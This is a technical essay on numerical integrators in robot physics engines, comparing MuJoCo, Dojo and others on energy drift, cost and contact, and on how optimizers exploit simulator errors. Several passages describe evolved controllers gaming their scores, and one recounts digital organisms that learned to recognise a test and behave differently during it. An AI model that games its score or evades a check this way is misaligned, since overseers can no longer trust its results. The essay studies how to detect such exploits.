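With inertia 2 − cos q, the signs reverse and the implicit option gains energy. It therefore does not always lose energy for linked bodies, although it does on MuJoCo's pendulum.

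The drift also depends on speed. When most of the energy is kinetic, doubling the speed roughly quadruples the fraction of energy gained or lost per second. A simulation that gains energy therefore gains it faster and faster until it diverges, while one that loses energy loses it more gradually as the mechanism slows down.

RK4 isn't symplectic and drifts too but, as on the unit spring, far too slowly to matter in a run of ordinary length.

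#### Why the developers pass over variational integrators

The main objection to variational integrators is the computing time they take. According to MuJoCo's documentation, they are "necessarily implicit when the inertia is configuration-dependent", which is the case for almost any robot described by joint angles.

The developers also wanted a model that defines the acceleration at each instant, independently of the time step, whereas a variational integrator defines only the motion from one step to the next. With such a model, users can apply higher-order methods such as RK4, calculate the forces that would produce a given motion, and run the dynamics backwards in time, which some optimization algorithms require.

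The discrete option removes this separation and requires an implicit solve, both of which the developers had objected to. They accepted these drawbacks to gain stability with stiff springs and contacts, not to conserve energy.

### Benchmarks across engines

#### Five engines in 2015

Erez and colleagues, who developed MuJoCo, compared it with Bullet, Havok, the Open Dynamics Engine (ODE) and PhysX in 2015. They built the same models in each engine, using only hinge joints and simple shapes. The complex models had no exact solution, so they compared each engine's results with a reference motion from the same engine, simulated with steps of 1/64 millisecond. They restarted the simulation from points along that motion with steps of up to 32 milliseconds and recorded how far the bodies strayed from it.

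They plotted this error against computing speed, which is fairer than comparing engines at equal step sizes. However, the test compares each engine's motion only with that engine's own results, so it cannot detect a missing force, such as the Coriolis forces that PhysX and Havok left out at the time.

| Engine | Steps per second, humanoid | Steps per second, 27 loose capsules | Largest step that kept a grasp |
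|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Euler | 14,500 | 3,600 | 16 ms |
| ODE | 9,100 | 23,700 | 0.25 ms |
| Havok | 5,000 | 6,200 | not tested |
| Bullet | 4,800 | 4,400 | 0.03 ms |
| PhysX | 3,800 | 5,200 | 2 ms |

MuJoCo was fastest on the humanoid and slowest on the loose objects that game engines handle well. The grasping test used a 35-joint arm and hand holding a capsule. All the tested engines held the capsule when the time step was small enough, but the largest time step that worked varied between engines by a factor of about 500.

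Without contact, RK4 conserved energy orders of magnitude better than the first-order methods. Its accuracy advantage disappeared when the models included contact, where forces change abruptly within a step. The engines that gave each body its own coordinates conserved linear momentum best. They were even more accurate with larger steps, probably because fewer steps mean fewer rounding errors.

#### SimBenchmark

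*SimBenchmark* compared Bullet, ODE, MuJoCo, DART and RaiSim, an engine the benchmark's creators were developing. It used Bullet 2.88, MuJoCo 1.5.0 and DART 6.4.0, so the results describe software from around 2018.

SimBenchmark's *ANYmal energy test* dropped a four-legged robot through the air with contact, damping and motors switched off. MuJoCo's RK4 conserved energy far better than any first-order method. RaiSim's midpoint version of Euler was second best and ran about ten times faster than MuJoCo's RK4.

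Adding contact changed the ranking. In SimBenchmark's *ANYmal momentum test*, ODE preserved momentum best because it represents each body separately, but it was very slow for a jointed robot. RK4 still did well, though it was less accurate than usual when contacts changed velocities suddenly. In the *Bouncing test*, the energy of elastically bouncing objects rose slightly over time because of errors in the contact impulses, which a better integrator for free motion would not correct.

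#### Dojo against MuJoCo

In a 2022 test, Howell and colleagues simulated a floating humanoid in Dojo and MuJoCo at equal step sizes, and only Dojo conserved momentum to machine precision. MuJoCo could have taken many more steps in the same computing time, so the test doesn't show which engine gives the smaller error for a given amount of computation.

In another test, a simulated Atlas humanoid fell onto a flat floor in MuJoCo and in Dojo. MuJoCo failed at a time step of 0.1 seconds. The robot's feet sank 28 millimetres into the floor at a step of 0.01 seconds and 46 millimetres at 0.001 seconds. Dojo kept the feet above the floor at all three step sizes. Shortening the step did not reduce the sinking in MuJoCo, so the result reflects its soft contact model as well as its integrator.

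Dojo also planned motions with larger time steps, using 0.1 seconds for a box and 0.05 seconds for a hopping robot, while MuJoCo needed 0.01 seconds for both. On the hopper, the plan found with Dojo had a cost of 8.9, against 26.7 with MuJoCo, though the models and cost functions were not identical. MuJoCo failed on a task that required lifting the box into the air. Overall, Howell and colleagues described the final results from the two engines as similar.

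None of these tests isolates the effect of the variational integrator, because Dojo also has a different contact model and can calculate how the result of a step responds to small changes in the state or the controls. Planners use these derivatives to improve a motion.

### What a step costs

The best direct comparison of integrators' computing time comes from one engine, MuJoCo. Its March 2023 changelog lists the time per step on one processor core for a model with 627 degrees of freedom.

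| Method | Time per step | Compared with Euler |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | 0.50 ms | 1 |
| implicitfast | 0.53 ms | 1.06 |
| implicit | 0.77 ms | 1.54 |
| implicit, before an update to its matrix calculations | 5.0 ms | 10 |

As the last two rows show, the developers made the implicit option more than six times faster by exploiting the zeros in its matrices, without changing the integration formula.

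RK4 needs about four times as much computation per step as Euler. It also evaluates the robot's control law several times within each step, so a program that calculates one motor command and then advances the simulation must be reorganized.

A variational step takes even longer to compute. Dojo simulated Atlas in real time at 65 steps per second on a laptop-class processor, or about 15 milliseconds of computing per step. MuJoCo took about 0.07 milliseconds per step on the humanoid in the 2015 benchmark. The ratio of roughly 200 is only a rough guide, because the computers, robots and contact models differed and Dojo was young research software. But in the planning and learning tests, Dojo's time steps covered only 5 to 10 times as much simulated time as MuJoCo's, which is not enough to offset a difference of that size.

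Larger steps also give a trajectory optimizer fewer unknowns, because a one-second motion needs 100 steps at 0.01 seconds but only 20 at 0.05 seconds. And they shorten the chain of derivatives that a learning algorithm has to multiply together, which helps because long chains can make those derivatives vanish or explode.

Dojo can calculate derivatives quickly by reusing the matrices from its equation solver. For Atlas, calculating all the derivatives of a step took the time of 3.7 simulation steps, while estimating them by changing one variable at a time would have taken the time of about 473. When Howell and colleagues trained simple walking controllers, using the derivatives reduced the number of simulation samples by a factor of 5 to 10. Both comparisons ran entirely in Dojo, so they do not show that it needs less computing time overall than an engine that simulates each step faster.

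#### Graphics processors

Reinforcement learning often involves simulating thousands of copies of a robot at once on a graphics processor. An explicit update suits this hardware because it performs the same operations in every copy, but an implicit solve may need three iterations in one copy and twenty in another.

Suppose one copy in a hundred needs extra iterations at any given step. Among 4,096 copies, at least one almost always will, and if the whole batch must finish before the next step, the others wait for it. Stopping every solve after a fixed number of iterations avoids the wait but makes the hardest solves less accurate.

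Contact solvers already have this problem, and a variational integrator would add to it. Single precision also makes convergence harder. MuJoCo Warp, the version of MuJoCo for graphics processors, was officially released in February 2026, and in June the MuJoCo developers improved their solvers' convergence in single precision. Dojo did not support graphics processors in 2022.

### Why speed and stability under contact have won

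Robots spend much of their time walking, grasping or pushing, and a simulator that fails at contact is useless for those tasks. In DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, competitors controlled a simulated Atlas robot in ODE. According to Erez and colleagues, the simulation was barely usable for at least six of the programme's nine months, and grasping took even longer to fix. A slipping grasp is an immediate problem, while a small energy drift may go unnoticed throughout a ten-second run.

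Contact also reduces the advantages of RK4 and symplectic integrators, because RK4 loses its high accuracy and a symplectic method's energy error is no longer bounded. MuJoCo's developers dropped their energy-conserving rule for free bodies because of problems during contact and in fluids.

Stiff motors also push developers toward implicit methods. DART's documentation warns that control settings that are stable at 1,000 steps per second may fail at 60. For a spring under semi-implicit Euler, dropping to 60 steps per second lowers the largest stable stiffness by a factor of about 280. Treating the damper or spring implicitly solves this problem, and in MuJoCo, moving from Euler to implicitfast adds only 6 percent to the computing time.

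The solver in Dojo, the variational alternative, is not guaranteed to find a solution at every step, and in 2022 the engine handled only simple collision shapes. Howell and colleagues expected its hard-contact model to still need more computation than MuJoCo's soft one even after further development. They had not yet tested whether controllers trained in Dojo work better on physical robots. Evidence that they do would be most likely to persuade engineers to accept the extra computation.

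## Whether these methods stop optimizers from exploiting the simulator

If an integrator balances energy exactly, an optimizer cannot gain energy from the time-stepping rule. Only some of the documented exploits relied on energy from this source. Evolved swimmers and soft robots took advantage of integration errors, but other simulated machines took advantage of software bugs, simplified physics or a badly chosen score.

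### Swimmers that twitched

In work published in 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks. His program tested each creature at a task such as swimming, kept the best ones and copied them with random changes to their bodies and controllers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), which Sims co-wrote, collects first-hand accounts of how such searches went wrong.

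His simulator first used a simple Euler method, which worked well for ordinary motion but accumulated errors in fast motion. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts quickly, and the energy added by these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. On a spring of angular frequency ω, explicit Euler adds energy at a rate proportional to hω², so a part that shakes ten times as fast gains energy a hundred times as fast. Semi-implicit Euler does not cause this gain on a plain spring, but it can on a jointed body whose inertia changes with its pose.

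An exact energy balance that included the muscles and the water's drag would have removed the gain. A symplectic or variational integrator might have removed most of it, but the energy theorems don't cover a body with muscles and drag. Sims chose accuracy instead, using a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method in his published simulator that estimated its own error and adjusted the step. He also warned that evolving creatures would inevitably find any energy leak, even one caused by rounding. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a video of the project, included outtakes of creatures that had found unexpected ways to cheat.

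### Soft robots that chose a large time step

Nick Cheney and his collaborators evolved soft robots made of cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells, which it treated as more stable. According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells then sank into the ground between steps before the simulator detected a collision. The force that pushed them out added energy, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

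When symplectic Euler is used with a contact spring, the largest possible energy gain grows with the square of the time step, so a body that doubles its step quadruples that limit. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, added damping at the ground and changed the rule for choosing the step. None of these changes guarantees that contact adds no energy. Applying a discrete gradient to the contact spring would guarantee this at any step size, as would using implicit Euler on flat ground. A symplectic integrator would not, because the stiffness changes abruptly at the surface.

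### Harvesting a bounded error

The energy error of a symplectic integrator stays bounded because the integrator nearly conserves one fixed energy function. A controller changes the forces at every step, so the bound no longer applies. It can also time its actions so that the errors keep the same sign.

The 1 kg body that bounced off a stiff wall gained 56 percent in energy when one sample fell exactly on the wall's surface. The percentage is the same at any speed, because the wall's force is proportional to how far the body has sunk into it. Ten bounces with this timing would therefore multiply the body's energy by 1.5625¹⁰, or about 87, while ten with random timing would roughly double it on average.

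The controller can time the bounces with little effort. Suppose the body flies between two such walls 1 m apart. At 1 m/s it moves 10 mm per step, so some sample always falls within 5 mm of the surface. The controller can close that gap by changing the speed by at most half a percent, which changes the kinetic energy by at most about 1 percent. The optimizer can exploit the error without detecting it, because well-timed bounces score better. With a discrete gradient, every bounce returns the same energy regardless of timing.

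A controller can also harvest energy without any contact. Put a unit mass on a unit spring under semi-implicit Euler, and add a motor that pushes outwards with half the spring's force, f = q/2, calculated at the start of each step. The total force is that of a weaker spring, so the oscillation continues within fixed bounds. The motor's work in one step is its force times the distance moved:

(q/2)(q_new − q) = ¼(q_new² − q²) − ¼(q_new − q)².

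Over many swings the first term cancels, but the second is never positive. The motor therefore absorbs energy in every swing, but the oscillation never weakens. With h = 0.1 and an amplitude of 1, the motor absorbs about 0.056 units per swing, or 11 percent of the energy in the fully stretched spring. A score that rewards a robot for recovering energy would count this as a real saving. Under an exact energy balance, the oscillation would lose the energy the motor absorbed.

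### Failed solvers and false contacts

In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system around MathEngine, a commercial physics engine, with a time step of 0.05 seconds. Some creatures evolved movements so violent that the joint solver failed to converge. The integrator then computed wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart. Taylor and Massey limited the joint forces, counted the engine's warnings and stopped any creature that triggered too many. They saw weaknesses in other engines too, including Havok, and concluded that evolutionary searches would almost inevitably run into them.

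An energy-conserving integrator would not have fixed this problem, because it too is guaranteed to conserve energy only when its equations are solved. A solver that always converges, as the convex one in CENIC should, addresses the cause more directly.

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a collision bug. When they brought the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way, the bug threw them into the air. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar fault in PhysX. In one test, a robot placed a 10-gram can in a basket and let go. PhysX wrongly detected an overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, and removed the overlap in a single step. The can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s, which added 2.4 joules of kinetic energy.

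A shorter time step could make this worse, because removing the same overlap in less time takes a higher speed. In a test with 300 resting positions, more solver iterations raised the can's median exit speed from 8.8 to 16.8 m/s. Limiting the separation speed to 0.1 m/s stopped the throws, and a smaller threshold in the collision detector removed the false contacts themselves.

An impact law that never adds energy would also have prevented the throw. The proof that Anitescu and Potra's time-stepping method adds no energy, for example, holds whether or not a contact is real. The can would still have wrongly hit an invisible obstacle, but it would not have gained energy from the collision.

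Zhou and colleagues studied policies that were already trained, so their results do not show an optimizer learning to use the fault. But some policy successes on the benchmark did depend on it. On five container tasks, one policy had 19 successes that included such an event, and 10 of them failed when the researchers replayed the same actions with a limit on the separation speed.

### What a correct energy account leaves open

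Some exploits use energy that the model does contain. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over the ground, they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. A centre of mass that drops by 1 m releases enough energy to move the body at 4.4 m/s. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

Others use forces that the model gets wrong. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, trained a controller for a soft robotic fish with a simple fluid model without a wake. Thrust in this model depends on the tail's speed, so a small, fast flutter works as well as a large, slow stroke. A policy that commanded the motor directly learned to flutter the tail. Only 44 percent of the power in its tail velocity lay below 4 Hz, compared with 92 percent in the experiments used to fit the model. Limiting the motor's speed did not help,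 because the policy made smaller strokes at a higher frequency.

An energy balance would include the motor's work during the flutter, but it would not show that the thrust is wrong or limit the motor. The simulated motor responded almost instantly, while the real one had a delay of about 14 milliseconds and a top speed of about 5 radians per second.

The researchers solved the problem by making the policy adjust a rhythmic signal with a capped frequency. This version worked on the physical fish without further tuning and reached within 20 cm of 13 of 22 fixed targets. They never tried the unconstrained policy on the fish, so they could not show that the flutter would have failed there.

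An optimizer can also exploit several errors covered in earlier sections without gaining any energy from the integrator:

- **Missed collisions.** At 10 m/s, a part moves 100 mm in a 0.01-second step and can pass through a thinner wall. Its energy stays exactly right.
- **Wrong friction.** If the program approximates friction with a four-cornered polygon, a robot can slide diagonally to meet less of it. Kurtz and Castro describe another fault, in the convex contact models of MuJoCo and Drake, where sliding objects hover at a distance proportional to their speed. Shorter steps do not remove it.
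- **Wrong timing.** An energy-conserving method can make a stiff leg spring oscillate too slowly. A controller tuned to that rhythm would be out of step on the real robot.

Ordinary bugs are more varied. In the video game *NERO*, robots evolved a wiggle that exploited a bug in the game engine and let them walk up vertical walls. In a 1997 simulation of aircraft landing on a carrier, the search found that an enormous braking force could overflow its variable and register as zero, which earned a perfect score for gentle braking. Comparing the aircraft's lost kinetic energy with the work done by the recorded force would have exposed the error.

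| Case | Source of the advantage | Symplectic integrator | Exact energy balance | Shorter steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitching swimmers | Euler error | may reduce it | prevents it | reduce it |
| Vibrating soft robots | late contact detection | no guarantee | prevents it if contact is included | reduce it |
| Exploding creatures | failed joint solve | no guarantee | no guarantee | often help |
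| Thrown cans | false overlap | does not help | prevents the throw if contact is included | may make it worse |
| Falling towers | real potential energy | does not help | does not help | do not help |
| Fluttering fish | simplified fluid model | does not help | does not help | do not help |
| Aircraft brake | number overflow | does not help | can reveal it | do not help |

### Experiments that change the integrator

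A direct test would change only the integrator, keeping the optimizer, robot, contact model and computing time the same. It would measure how much spurious energy the winning behaviours used. No such experiment appears to have been published for evolution or reinforcement learning. MuJoCo would suit this test because it offers several integrators for the same model.

The closest comparison comes from trajectory optimization, where Ober-Blöbaum, Junge and Marsden planned the motion of a two-link arm and changed only how the planner discretized it. Conserving momentum more accurately barely reduced the torque used. The arm had no contacts, and the test lasted only one unit of time, so an optimizer had little chance to repeat a favourable error.

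Howell and colleagues ran the same planning algorithm in Dojo and MuJoCo. In the task of pushing a box to the right, MuJoCo's plan had a slightly lower cost than Dojo's (13.5 against 14.5) but took 95 iterations instead of 30. Dojo did better on the hopping robot. However, the engines differ in more than their integrators, and the researchers did not look for exploits.

In *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) compared policies trained in two kinds of learned model. One was an ordinary neural network, and the other learned the mass matrix and potential energy and calculated the motion from them. After accounting for the motors' work, the structured model had a much smaller energy error on every task. On a simple pendulum, policies trained in the two models earned almost the same average score, 787.3 and 786.7. On the acrobot, a two-link arm with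 a motor at only one joint, the policy trained in the ordinary model failed with a score of 765, while the one trained in the structured model succeeded with 912.

The difference was large only on tasks where small errors grow quickly. But the structured model also predicted the motion more accurately, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of energy conservation. The experiment also left out contact and friction, and it does not show that the ordinary policies failed because they exploited energy errors.

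### Conservation by construction or checks afterwards

The main argument for building conservation into the integrator is that an optimizer can repeat any small error that a tolerance allows. An energy gain of 0.1 percent per contact multiplies the energy by 2.7 over 1,000 contacts. If the integrator balances energy exactly, only solver and rounding errors remain for the optimizer to repeat.

A search can also find candidates that evade a check. Lehman and colleagues describe how the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognize the test's inputs and stop copying themselves during the test. A robot search that rejects candidates whose energy error exceeds a threshold could similarly favour those that stay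 just below it.

The argument for accurate stepping is that it improves the whole motion instead of one quantity. Kurtz and Castro point out that aerospace and car engineers have long used error-controlled integrators because these separate numerical errors from errors in the model. Tightening the tolerance brings the computed motion, including its timing, closer to the model's true motion. It does not correct errors in the model, so the fish would still flutter.

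Checks can find faults unrelated to the integrator. The simplest check is to replay the winning behaviour with a much shorter step. At 0.001 seconds, the bounce that gained 56 percent gains at most 0.4 percent, so a score that depended on it would fall sharply. If the motion is chaotic, the replay will follow a different path anyway, so the researcher has to compare average scores over many runs.

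Watching the result also helps catch exploits. *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a student's evolved soft robot whose score rose and levelled off as expected. A video showed that the robot was flying away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation.

More formal checks work well in simple systems. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, tested whether simulated motions obeyed known constraints and conservation laws. With noise-free data, their method identified the broken law for all 15 faults they inserted. But the integrator limited what the method could detect. The standard acrobot benchmark uses fourth-order Runge–Kutta with a step of 0.2 seconds, and its energy drifts by about 0.36 percent. At that step size, the method could not identify even a 30 percent error in a link's mass, but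 with a step of 0.05 seconds it could identify an error of 0.1 percent. The method does not cover walking or other tasks with many contacts.

Prediction error may not be a sufficient check for learned simulators. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained policies in nine versions of one learned simulator and ran those policies in a physics model. Only three versions produced policies that could walk. The study could not determine whether versions with lower error over 100 predicted steps produced better policies. The nine versions differed only in how much the researchers had compressed them.

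For tasks with contact, Zhou and colleagues' tool records every physics step and flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or the robot could make them move. It then replays the episode with only one simulation setting changed. Human reviewers agreed with 37 of 40 flags on the can-and-basket task, but on two other benchmarks fewer than a third of the flags were real faults. In one simulator, recording adds 7.5 to 11.6 milliseconds of computing time to each 4-millisecond step, which is acceptable for auditing finished policies but slow for training.
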